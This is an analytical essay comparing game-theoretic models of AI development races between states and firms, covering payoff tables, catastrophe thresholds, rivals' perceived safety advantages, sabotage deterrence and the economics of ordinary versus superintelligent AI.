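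For two equal states, the paper's formulas give these payoffs:

| Cost of catastrophe, in safe wins | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.50 | −0.33 | −0.43 | Stag hunt |
| 10 | −0.53 | 0.50 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Harmony |

The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and it becomes a harmony game at about 8.9 times. Both thresholds fall when there is less to gain from winning or when luck matters more. If the loser still gets 30 per cent of what a safe winner gets, they fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the luck parameter cuts the racing state's chance of beating a paused rival to 68 per cent, and the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

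In this model, a state that pauses still wins 18 per cent of the time against an equal rival that races, so "pause" is a misleading word. Holding back can be the better reply to a racing rival only because of that chance of a safe win. If a paused state could never win, racing would be the better reply at any value of C, and harmony would disappear. Roussel and colleagues offer their results as support for a moratorium on superintelligence, but the harmony they find is between states that develop it carefully and doesn't carry over to states that stop.

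The model is more persuasive when one country has a comfortable lead. Suppose one state would win 88 per cent of the time if both raced or both paused. If a catastrophe would be between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good, the leader does best to pause even though its rival races, since it still has a 62 per cent chance of winning. The laggard does best to race, because otherwise it has little chance of winning. So a leader may be able to slow down without an agreement, but that won't necessarily lead its rival to slow down too.

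### Why the thresholds differ

The thresholds in these models look far apart: a 45 per cent risk, a formula that can give 1 or 50 per cent, a loss of 20, and a loss equal to 1.6 safe wins. Much of the difference comes from the units. To compare the thresholds, we can fix the risk at 15 per cent and measure the gain from winning and the loss from catastrophe relative to both sides holding back. We can then ask how many times larger the loss must be than the gain before building alone becomes worse than holding back.

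- In Grace's game from AI Impacts, it has to be 5 times worse. The builder pays a tenth of the prize in costs.
- In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, it has to be 5.7 times worse. The builder pays nothing and is sure to finish first if its rival holds back.
- In the model by Abraham and colleagues, it has to be about 4.3 times worse, if c stands for a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe and a country that accelerates alone finishes first 82 per cent of the time.
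- In the model by Roussel and colleagues, it has to be 4.2 times worse.

The last of these corresponds to the 1.6 safe wins above. Roussel and colleagues measure from a safe defeat, which is worth 0, so a safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe −1.6. If both states pause, each expects 0.5. Compared with that, winning is a gain of only 0.5, and a catastrophe is a loss of 2.1.

The models mostly agree about when a state gains by building alone. At a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, it no longer gains once catastrophe is four to six times as bad as winning is good. The remaining differences depend on how likely a lone builder is to win and how much it must spend.

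The same pattern appears when firms can change speed as they go. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance their AI while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, there is some risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If that risk is low, racing is stable but lasting restraint by both firms is not. If it is intermediate, racing and restraint are both stable, as in a stag hunt. If it is high, only restraint is stable. The leading firm can reduce the danger for everyone by stopping until safety research catches up. Restraint is easier to sustain when safety research is faster. It is also easier when firms are patient, because a firm that cares more about later profits has more to lose in a disaster.

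When stopping and racing are both stable, the result depends on what each side expects of the other. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which models two firms facing a shared disaster, finds that every equilibrium ends in disaster when neither firm has much trust that the other is rational. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria.

### Does a second builder add to the danger?

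The models disagree much more about what a state should do once its rival is building. In Grace's game and the model by Roussel and colleagues, holding back becomes the better reply when the risk of disaster is high enough. In the other two one-round models, it is never the better reply unless disaster is certain. The answer depends largely on whether two projects are more dangerous than one.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) isolates this in a simple game. Two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one, and so on. A player that starts the process gets a benefit of 1, none of it taken from the other player, but also causes expected damage of r to each player. If both start it, the expected damage to each could be 2r, on the assumption that the two risks add up. It could also still be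 r, on the assumption that such processes are either always disastrous or never disastrous, so a second one adds no risk. Conitzer thinks the truth is probably in between, so the middle column below uses 1.5r.

| Damage from one builder (r) | Second builder doubles it | Second builder adds half | Second builder adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Deadlock | Deadlock | Deadlock |
| 3/4 | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock |
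| 3/2 | Harmony | Stag hunt | Stag hunt |

The last column contains no prisoner's dilemma at any value of r. If r is below 1, each player is glad to build and doesn't mind the other building too. If r is above 1, nobody wants to start building. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player must be able to gain at the other's expense. In the first column, each player decides whether to build without counting the damage it adds to the other. In Grace's game, the builder takes the other side's wealth.

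*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies that compete for a commercial prize, each bearing only part of the hazard that its own speed creates. In the main example, the companies reach the end of the dangerous period in 18 months when they race, compared with 69 months under a common rule chosen to suit them all. The probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent when they race and about 4 per cent under the rule. Most of that difference comes from the competition for the prize. But Gan set the strength of the competition so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. The model helps to explain what could drive such a race, but we can't use it to predict whether real companies would race in the face of a 75 per cent risk.

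Conitzer compares the stag hunt in the last column to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If the walls are as flammable as they fear, a single candle will burn down the house, so neither would light one if they lived there alone. But if one tenant lights candles every evening, the other faces the danger anyway and might as well enjoy some too. Conitzer's best explanation for how two sensible people could end up in this strange position is habit. They used to light tiny candles that did no harm, and now the shops sell only enormous ones. AI companies may similarly expect one another to press on because pressing on was fairly safe with earlier systems.

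Which column is right depends on how the AIs would fail. If two countries use much the same methods, and those methods either work for both or fail for both, a second project adds little danger. If disasters come from separate mistakes in each project, the second could add nearly as much danger as the first. The first superintelligence might also prevent any other from appearing, in which case only its own flaws matter. Papenhausen assumes this, but notes in a discussion under the essay that dropping the assumption would make harmony possible over a wide range.

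Suppose the payoffs are the essay's, and each project that goes ahead has a separate chance q of ending in catastrophe, even if the other finishes first. When both build, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − q)². Joining a rival that is already building therefore raises the risk by q(1 − q), and is worthwhile only if q is below W/|D|, the value of winning divided by the harm of catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when q is below 10 per cent, a stag hunt only from 10 to about 11 per cent, and harmony above that. A government that believed the risks were separate would have no reason to build at a risk of 15 per cent, even if it were sure that its rival would.

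### What would bring the prisoner's dilemma back

Someone who thinks AI is a prisoner's dilemma can accept all this algebra and put in different numbers, most simply a lower risk. If the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent, the formula for q* implies that catastrophe must be 19 times as bad as winning is good before building alone stops being worthwhile. If the risk is one in a thousand, it must be 999 times as bad.

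None of these models measures the risk. Grace chose 50 per cent as an illustration, and Abraham and colleagues give c no value. Gan runs the model at both 75 and 25 per cent and says these are inputs to a scenario, not estimates. Roussel and colleagues get their 15 per cent from surveys of experts. They report that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, and that in a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent put the chance of a disaster on that scale at 10 per cent or more. But the model requires the risk that a state adds by racing instead of pausing, which a forecast about AI in general doesn't provide. If careful development also carried a risk of 5 per cent, racing at 15 per cent would add only 10 percentage points.

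Before the first atomic test, there was a serious fear that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. Scientists calculated that the chance was small. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that if the chance had been high enough, building the bomb would have been a stag hunt too. Nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence. Conitzer doubts that we even have a coherent way to think about what would happen if AI began to improve itself rapidly, and found at a recent workshop on the subject that people imagined quite different outcomes.

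Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk, who is also building AI, have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 per cent or more, according to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. At 10 per cent, the race is a prisoner's dilemma for someone who thinks that catastrophe is less than nine times as bad as winning is good. That seems a strange view of human extinction, but someone could hold it.

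One way to arrive there is to think that the prize is enormous. If the winner gets to decide how the rest of history goes, W might be as large as |D|, and the threshold goes back up to 50 per cent. This view is hard to hold on behalf of a country that is already rich and fairly safe, because the country would have to regard its present situation as no better than halfway between extinction and victory.

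A superintelligence that stayed under control might also bring benefits that don't depend on who built it, such as cures for diseases. Suppose that winning is worth 10, catastrophe costs 100, and both sides would get an extra 5 from any superintelligence that its builder controlled. Without the extra 5, building alone pays up to a risk of about 9 per cent. With it, building alone pays up to 13 per cent. But below about 5 per cent, each side would now rather race than see both hold back for good, so the game is deadlock. Large shared benefits therefore strengthen the case for building while weakening the claim that everyone is trapped in a race they wish they could leave. (If holding back only delays the benefits, they count for less, because both sides can still have them later.)

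The people who decide may also care less about extinction than everyone else does. The companies in Gan's model can lose only their own stakes, and those in Fudenberg and Koh's can lose only future profits. Such a company loses no more from extinction than from bankruptcy. If winning would double its value, |D| equals W and the threshold is 50 per cent. Grace made a similar point in Time, writing that whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people but could matter a great deal to researchers and investors who want fame and fortune.

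Age could have the same effect. One of the less altruistic motives Grace lists in the AI Impacts essay is the fear of dying just before AI makes very long lives possible. A leader who cares only about his own life, has 20 years left, and expects a successful AI to give him 180 more would accept any risk of death below 90 per cent. He wouldn't be in a prisoner's dilemma, though, because he would want the AI whoever built it and would oppose even a ban that both sides kept.

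So leaders could be in a prisoner's dilemma while their citizens are in a stag hunt. This may be the most worrying possibility, because better information about the risk might not change what such leaders do. But the arms-race argument usually comes with a much stronger claim, that building is in the interest of the whole country.

Grace also reports a different defence of racing, heard from friends. They argued that even if superintelligence will probably kill everyone, there is a small chance that it won't, and then it matters enormously which side controls it. The other side might be more foolish, or might fix its present values in place for ever. This could justify racing even when the risk is very high, since a large enough W can outweigh almost any loss from building. But the argument assumes that the other side is "going to build powerful AI anyway", so it gives no reason to build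 if the other side would hold back.

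## Should a state race if its rival is already racing?

If a rival loses control of its superintelligence, a country that stayed out of the race suffers along with everyone else. A government can therefore reason that it faces the danger either way and might as well try to win. This argument is the strongest part of the case for racing, because it doesn't require anyone to believe the danger is small.

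The finance scholar David Tan turned this reasoning into a model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025, revised May 2026). In the model, the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to whether a country tries to deploy first.

### Why the catastrophe cancels out

Two countries are close to finishing AGI, and each must decide whether to deploy it before the other does. Tan calls the country that deploys first the leader and the other the follower. The model needs four quantities:

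- V is the value of the prize.
- p is the chance that the AI is safe, which rises with the time spent on safety research.
- C is what a catastrophe costs each country.
- I is the investment that the leader makes.

The leader pays I. It wins the prize if its AI is safe and suffers the catastrophe if it isn't:

Leader's payoff = pV − (1 − p)C − I

The follower pays nothing. In the simplest version it gets no share of the prize, but it suffers the same catastrophe:

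Follower's payoff = −(1 − p)C

A country would rather lead than follow if the first payoff is larger than the second. Both contain the term (1 − p)C, so it drops out of the comparison. What remains is pV > I, or

V > I/p

To find out whether deploying is worth its risk, we have to compare the leader's payoff with 0, which is what each country gets if nobody deploys. The catastrophe now counts in full:

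V > (I + (1 − p)C)/p

Suppose the investment is 1, the AI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe, and a catastrophe causes a loss of 100. Deploying first is better than following if the prize is worth more than 2, but deploying is worth the risk only if the prize is worth more than 102. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If a catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000, the range runs from 2 to 1,002. The lower limit stays at 2, so a worse catastrophe doesn't change either country's incentive to deploy first, but it widens the range of prizes for which doing so isn't worth the risk.

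Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A country that doesn't strike first normally survives, so its payoff from waiting is 0, and the full harm from retaliation counts against striking. With the same numbers, striking first would be the better choice only if it were worth more than 102. Fear of destruction deters the attacker because waiting is safe, whereas in the AI model waiting is no safer than going ahead.

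The result looks less strange when we write out the whole game. Suppose that if both countries try to deploy first, each has an even chance of succeeding, and only the winner pays for the investment.

| Prize | Deploys alone (T) | Neither deploys (R) | Both try (P) | Rival deploys alone (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −50.5 | 0 | −50.25 | −50 | Harmony |
| 50 | −26 | 0 | −38 | −50 | Stag hunt |
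| 150 | 24 | 0 | −13 | −50 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 250 | 74 | 0 | 12 | −50 | Deadlock |

So the suicide region is a stag hunt. With a prize of 50, each country would hold back if it expected the other to, and would try to deploy first if it didn't. The prisoner's dilemma begins at 102, and deadlock begins at 202. (Tan also arrives at 202, by asking when deployment is worth its risk to the two countries together.)

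Countries race in the suicide region of Tan's model because it assumes the rival is racing. Tan describes the rival's acceleration as "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, both countries can still choose, but the shared harm cancels out there too. With the payoffs above, a country whose rival has accelerated gains 20 by doing the same.

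Tan's equations leave out one incentive to race, which is the harm of being defeated. According to an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, states will race because they see certain defeat and the loss of sovereignty as worse than a high risk of catastrophe. In the equations, however, a follower whose rival's AI is safe gets 0, the same as if nobody had deployed. If that follower got −2 instead, the lower limit in the example would fall from 2 to 0, and a country would try to deploy first even if the prize were worthless.

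Giving the follower part of the prize would help, but only if the share were large. A 25 per cent share raises the lower limit from 2 to 4, and a 45 per cent share raises it to 20. The follower would need about 49.5 per cent to raise it to 202, where deployment is worthwhile for the two countries together.

Tan also predicts that a smaller AI disaster would not slow the race, because it would mainly convince governments that C is large. It could also convince them that AI is less safe than they thought, but that has little effect in the model either. If p falls from 50 to 10 per cent, the lower limit rises only from 2 to 10, while the upper limit rises from 102 to 910. But in a stag hunt, a disaster could lead each government to expect restraint from the other if it frightened both and each knew that the other was frightened. This could happen even if the lower limit did not change.

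### When each side thinks it is safer

In the model so far, both countries are equally likely to build a safe AI. A government that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, because it thinks that would spare the world a more dangerous AI. Tan calls this extra gain the "saviour premium". It equals C multiplied by the difference between the two countries' chances of building a safe AI.

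A country may want to deploy first even if it thinks its own AI is only slightly safer than its rival's. In the example, suppose it thinks its own AI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has 49. The premium is 100 × 0.01 = 1, which covers the whole investment, so the country would deploy first even if there were no prize. If the loss from a catastrophe were 1,000, the premium would be 10. The size of the catastrophe now matters again, and a larger one gives the country more reason to deploy. The people who are most afraid of AI can therefore be the most determined to build it first. Tan thinks the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified their work in this way.

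Two rivals cannot both be right that their own AI is the safer one. Suppose each country thinks its own AI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and the other's has a 40 per cent chance. Each then believes that going first saves both countries an expected loss of 10. A country that has the two figures the wrong way round causes that loss by going ahead of a safer rival. This mistake is hard to discover, because each country knows its own precautions in detail but the other's mostly from rumour. People who want to race for other reasons can also use the supposed safety advantage to justify themselves.

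The risk of catastrophe cancels out of the decision only if the rival's AI would be just as dangerous as the country's own. A country that thought its rival's AI would be safer would have a reason to wait. If its own AI had a 50 per cent chance of being safe and the rival's had a 60 per cent chance, it would do better to go first only if the prize was worth more than 22. The threshold would be the same if the rival was equally careful but needed another year to deploy, and p, the chance that an AI is safe, rose from 50 to 60 per cent in that time.

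### How much danger does a second racer add?

In Tan's model, a country can't make catastrophe more likely by trying to deploy first, because only one AI is ever deployed and it is equally dangerous whoever deploys it. This may fairly describe the last few days of a race. But a government usually has to decide years earlier whether to start or speed up a project, and that decision may make the whole race more dangerous.

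Suppose winning is worth 1, losing costs 1 and a catastrophe costs 10. If the rival races alone, it is sure to win, and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent. A country that holds back then expects

0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−10) = −1.9

If the state joins the race, it has an even chance of winning. The possible gain and loss cancel out, leaving only the risk of catastrophe. If that risk is r, the state's expected payoff is −10r, which is better than staying out only if r is below 19 per cent.

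Two independent risks of 10 per cent combine to exactly 19 per cent, so a country that thought the two projects would fail for separate reasons would be indifferent between joining and staying out. If it thought the projects would succeed or fail together, r would stay at 10 per cent and the country should join. If it thought competition would also make both sides more careless, r could rise above 19 per cent, in which case the country should stay out.

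The limit depends on how bad a catastrophe would be:

| Cost of catastrophe | Highest risk at which joining pays | Risk that joining may add |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 45 points |
| 10 | 19% | 9 points |
| 100 | 10.9% | 0.9 points |

The total risk of catastrophe is therefore a poor guide to whether a country should join a race. A country could be right to join a race with a 50 per cent risk if joining added nothing to that risk. But if joining would raise the risk from 10 to 12 per cent, and a catastrophe would be a hundred times as bad as losing the race, the country could be right to stay out.

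How bad defeat would be also matters here, although it made no difference to whether a country should build when its rival was holding back. If losing has a payoff of −5 instead of −1 and a catastrophe stays at −10, the limit rises from 19 to about 44 per cent. Someone who expects a rival's victory to bring permanent tyranny therefore has a much stronger case for joining the race.

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their result would change if a second country's acceleration increased the danger. In the example above, a country gained 20 by accelerating once its rival had done so. If its acceleration also raised the shared harm by more than 20, the country would do better to stay at the baseline pace.

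### How rivalry makes both sides less careful

A second project can be dangerous even if it never finishes, because it gives the first one a reason to hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early model of this effect, and much of the later work on AI races builds on it.

In their model, each team has an ability that depends on luck, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which is safe with a probability equal to that team's safety level. A team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe AI at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

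Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 start at complete safety and know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own. Having the highest possible ability rather than the lowest helps a team win as much as dropping all its precautions would. If one team cuts its safety by a percentage point, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 51 per cent. The cut also adds a percentage point of risk, but only in the half of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain is twice the loss, so both teams make the cut. They stop at 50 per cent safety, because a win is then worth only half as much and the gain from a further cut no longer outweighs the loss.

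The formulas in the paper also cover teams that know more. They give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

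A team with no rivals would take every precaution, so all the danger in the table comes from competition. Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team takes part, but we can use their formulas to ask whether a second team should enter. Suppose it must decide before it learns its own ability, and each team will later know only its own. With an enmity of 0.5, the second team's expected payoff is 0.33 if it enters. If it stays out, its rival takes every precaution and the second team gets 0.5. Entering is better only if enmity is above about 0.77, meaning the team values a rival's safe AI at less than a quarter of its own.

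This probably overstates the case for staying out. A real company or government might cut corners to please investors, to beat a third competitor, or because it doesn't believe in the danger. In those cases, one rival leaving the race would not by itself make it more cautious.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information tends to make a race more dangerous, as the first column of the table suggests. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, qualified this by letting luck affect who wins. When two states learn each other's abilities, they may relax if they find they are far apart, or cut safety drastically if they find they are nearly level. Openness is usually safer than secrecy when luck matters a lot. Secrecy can be safer when a small lead almost guarantees victory, because neither side knows that the race is close.

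Historical examples are mixed on whether secrecy prevents a race. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik openly, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite four months later. But secrecy about Soviet missiles fed American fears of a missile gap, while South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs without setting off a race.

They also found that both sides become less careful when the loser's precautions affect the chance of disaster too, for example because both sides run dangerous tests along the way. Each side bears the full delay caused by its own caution but gets only part of the protection. When nobody knows any state's ability and enmity is at its highest, each of two states takes half as many precautions if both states' efforts count equally as it would if only the winner's counted.

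They also find that the worse a disaster would be, the more careful racing states generally are. This doesn't contradict Tan. A country that treats the risk as fixed can ignore it when deciding whether to go first, but a country that chooses its own level of safety changes the risk in every case where it wins. So even a government with good reason to race has good reason to be careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues, like Armstrong's team, assume that both states compete. They suggest that a fuller model should let a state stay out, since most countries have never tried to build nuclear weapons.

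### Is the rival certain to carry on?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that racing may be justified if the rival is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that a state's own behaviour affects what its rival does. A government that announces a race gives its rival evidence to justify racing too.

Suppose, in the example where winning is worth 1, losing −1 and a catastrophe −10, that the rival will certainly carry on if the country joins the race but might stop if the country holds back. Both get 0 if the rival stops, but the country that held back gets −1.9, as before, if the rival carries on. The table shows how likely the rival must be to stop for holding back to be the better choice.

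| Risk of catastrophe with two racers | Payoff from joining | Chance of stopping that makes holding back better |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.0 | above 47% |
| 13% | −1.3 | above 32% |
| 16% | −1.6 | above 16% |
| 19% | −1.9 | any chance at all |

If joining the race would add no danger, the country should hold back only if doing so has an almost even chance of getting the rival to stop, which is a lot to expect. If joining would raise the risk to 16 per cent, a chance of about one in six is enough to justify holding back. So holding back can be the better choice even when a government is fairly sure that its rival will keep racing.

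Tan's argument is strongest at the end of a race, when a rival is about to deploy and nothing a government says will change that. Governments may be tempted to use its conclusion much earlier, when it applies less well because a rival building data centres this year has not yet decided to deploy a superintelligence it can't control.

### Could it be better to make the rival's AI safer?

A country that can't persuade its rival to stop may still be able to make the rival's AI less dangerous. In an example from Grace's essay for AI Impacts, the rival puts all its effort into speed and none into safety. Grace finds that the country should put everything into safety, because half of its safety work also protects the rival's AI. This holds even though the country then has no chance of finishing first, compared with an even chance if it put everything into speed, and the rival is slightly more likely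 to waste a good outcome. An AI built without safety work has a 7 per cent chance of destroying everyone and a further 7 per cent chance of making a mediocre future permanent.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose the best future is worth 1, a good future under the rival is worth 0.95, and extinction or a mediocre future is worth 0.

If the country races, the winner's AI has had no safety work and turns out well 86 per cent of the time. Each side wins half the time, so the country expects about 0.84. If the country works only on safety, the rival is certain to win. The rival's AI now has a half chance of being safe, and otherwise still turns out well 86 per cent of the time, which makes 93 per cent overall. The country values a good outcome from the rival's AI at 0.95, so it expects about 0.88.

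In this simplified version, safety work beats racing as long as a good future under the rival is worth more than 0.86 times as much as one under the country itself. This threshold equals the chance that an AI built without safety work turns out well. If that chance were only half, safety work would be the better choice even if the country valued the rival's future at just over half of its own. The more dangerous AI is, the more objectionable a rival has to be before racing against it makes sense. Someone who thinks a rival's victory would be nearly worthless should still race in this example.

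The example depends on the rival using the safety work. If the rival ignored it, the country would have given up its chance of winning for nothing. A rival might also respond to safer methods by going faster. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races for risky technology, finds that states can offset a gain in safety by taking more risk. It also finds that a state that is behind, if it is only moderately hostile or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. The best rival to help is therefore one that already wants to avoid disaster but lacks the means.

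### Stopping the rival by force

A government could also try to stop the rival's project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a system of deterrence that they call mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might begin with spying and covert interference, go on to cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. Each state would know its rivals could do this, so none would make the bid.

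The threat lowers T, the payoff for building alone in the earlier games, because a country gains nothing from a race that its rivals won't let it finish. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest keeping the system stable by making the steps of escalation clear in advance and building data centres far from cities. They deny that they are calling for attacks.

The threat of sabotage works only if a state would rather carry it out than let its rival build. In the example where the rival alone creates a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, a state that stands by has an expected payoff of −1.9. Suppose sabotage is certain to stop the rival but might start a war, and that a war would be as bad as an AI catastrophe, at −10. Sabotage is then better than standing by if the chance of war is below 19 per cent, and better than joining the race if that chance is below the risk of catastrophe with two racers.

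But sabotage may only delay the rival, and a country that has to repeat it risks war each time. If each attack carries a 5 per cent risk of war, four attacks carry a combined risk of nearly 19 per cent, and at that point the country is barely better off than if it had let the rival build.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, models the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma over sabotage. Both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but in the single-round game each does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. Root then adds powerful new weapons that AI might produce, repeated rounds and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. The effect of repetition is surprising, because the threat of later punishment usually makes restraint easier. Cooperation becomes possible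 when Root includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AI to other states.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states will rarely have to carry out their threats, whereas the countries Root describes do. Which outcome is more likely depends partly on how well each side can see what the other is doing. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everybody can observe, but sabotage has to come before the rival finishes its AI, so a government must act on an estimate of how close the rival is and what it intends. It could mistake an ordinary commercial project for a bid for dominance. A country that fears sabotage also has reason to hide or bury its data centres, which makes such mistakes more likely.

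In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that threats of preventive war are credible and proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead. If the rival doesn't believe the threat, it will go on building, and the country that made it must then back down or attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among the main dangers of racing, because if states believe that the first AGI will let its owner dominate them, they have a motive to attack before anyone finishes it. They still leave room for carefully designed deterrence as an alternative to a race.

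A country can also prepare to withstand a rival's lead without trying to win the race or stop it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against an opponent's AI-enabled forces. If such preparations removed all the harm of losing in the example above, the highest risk at which the country would still be better off joining the race would fall from 19 to about 14 per cent. It would stay above 10 per cent, the risk from the rival alone, because the chance of winning would still be a reason to race. Defences against a rival's army might not help if the rival lost control of its AI.

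## In what other ways is building AI unlike building weapons?

Companies would build AI even if they had no rivals, because people pay to use it, whereas a country with no enemies has little reason to buy battleships. AI also differs from weapons in how its owners might use it, how much the winner gains, how many can build it, and what winning might do to the winner's own country. Some of these differences strengthen the argument that building is the best choice whatever the rival does, and others weaken it.

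### AI earns money

Civilian earnings are part of b, the benefit of building that doesn't depend on the rival. They raise the two payoffs for building, T and P, by the same amount and don't change the payoffs for not building, R and S, so they strengthen the case for building whether or not the rival builds. If b exceeds the cost k, the game is deadlock.

Ordinary AI looks like deadlock. The research group Epoch AI has found that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, and that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster than for any earlier transformative technology (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are not aiming for AGI (Chan 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*). A government with that goal would keep building ordinary AI even if every American company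 closed.

Superintelligence may be different, because a ban on it would let both sides keep their ordinary AI. Suppose ordinary AI brings each country 5 and costs it 3. Going on to superintelligence would bring another 4 on average, cost another 2, and carry a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe with a loss of 100. If neither country gains an advantage over the other, each ends up with −1 if both go on to superintelligence, 0 under a ban on all AI, and 2 under a ban on superintelligence alone. Katzke and Futerman suggest that several narrow systems, each superhuman at one kind of work, might bring much the same economic benefits as AGI. If so, the extra benefit of superintelligence would be even smaller. Falling prices also strengthen the case for a ban on superintelligence alone, because a country that stopped at today's best models would get more out of them each year.

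But the same companies, chips and engineers produce both, and the income from one model pays for the next. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI. That would be true of a secret government laboratory, but less true of a company that reaches superintelligence by improving a product it already sells. Such a company would have to give up ordinary income well before it reached the dangerous point, and it would have a commercial reason to place that point as far ahead as possible.

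### When building is also using

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, but none has used one in war since 1945. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash's argument that there is no such gap between having AI and using it. A country that held back from building AI would then have nothing to respond with when a rival used its own, and it couldn't start building when "the missiles are already in the air".

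If Ash is right, the case for racing is stronger. T rises because a sole builder need not fear retaliation, and S falls because a country that is left behind never catches up. In an earlier example, a prisoner's dilemma became harmony when the rival could catch up in two years, because such a short lead wasn't worth building for. If nobody can catch up, that reason for restraint disappears. The threat of later punishment can't discourage racing either, because the loser can't punish anyone.

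P, the payoff when both countries build, is also lower. Two countries with nuclear weapons can settle into a stand-off that costs them only money, but a race to build a weapon that acts as soon as it exists will end with one country winning and the other losing, or with both destroyed. This gives both countries more reason to want a ban, although it doesn't make it any safer for one to hold back alone.

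The argument combines two different outcomes, however. If the builder loses control, then building is indeed using, but the AI attacks the builder too. Ash's fear is of a rival whose AI does what it is told. That rival could tell it to do nothing, just as the United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to conquer the Soviet Union. (This is little comfort to the loser, who would depend on the winner's goodwill. The Soviet Union was also able to end the American monopoly, which a country with a superintelligence might not allow.)

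The loser could also retaliate with nuclear weapons, which China, Russia and the United States would all still have on the day one of them finished a superintelligence. Oppenheimer's committee similarly argued in 1949 that atomic bombs would be enough to answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb. Suppose conquest is worth 10 to the winner and suffering nuclear retaliation is worth −50. The winner should attack only if it is more than 83 per cent sure that its AI can disable the other side's weapons first. So Ash's claim holds only if superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence.

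### How large is the prize?

Katzke and Futerman treat that as one of two conditions for a decisive military advantage. The other is that superintelligence must bring a sudden leap in military power. If the improvement were gradual, other states could keep up by running their own projects, or could see the advantage coming and interfere.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. A country might have to reach level 30 while its rivals were still at level 15 before it could overpower them, whereas people who favour racing seem to assume that, at some level, being one level ahead is enough. Military strength also depends on having many weapons such as drones, and a better AI can't produce these overnight if factories and robots improve slowly.

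A smaller or less certain prize reduces both g, the gain from being the only builder, and l, the loss from being the only one without. Suppose that building costs 3, and that being the only builder is worth 10 if the advantage is decisive and 1 if it isn't. Building alone is then worthwhile if the chance of a decisive advantage is above 22 per cent. Suppose also that the country without AI would lose 100 if its rival's advantage were decisive, because it would lose its independence, and 1 otherwise. Matching a rival that builds is then worthwhile if the chance is above 2 per cent. Between 2 and 22 per cent, the game is a stag hunt, in which each country does best to build only if its rival does. As a decisive advantage becomes less likely, the reason to build alone therefore disappears well before the reason to match a rival.

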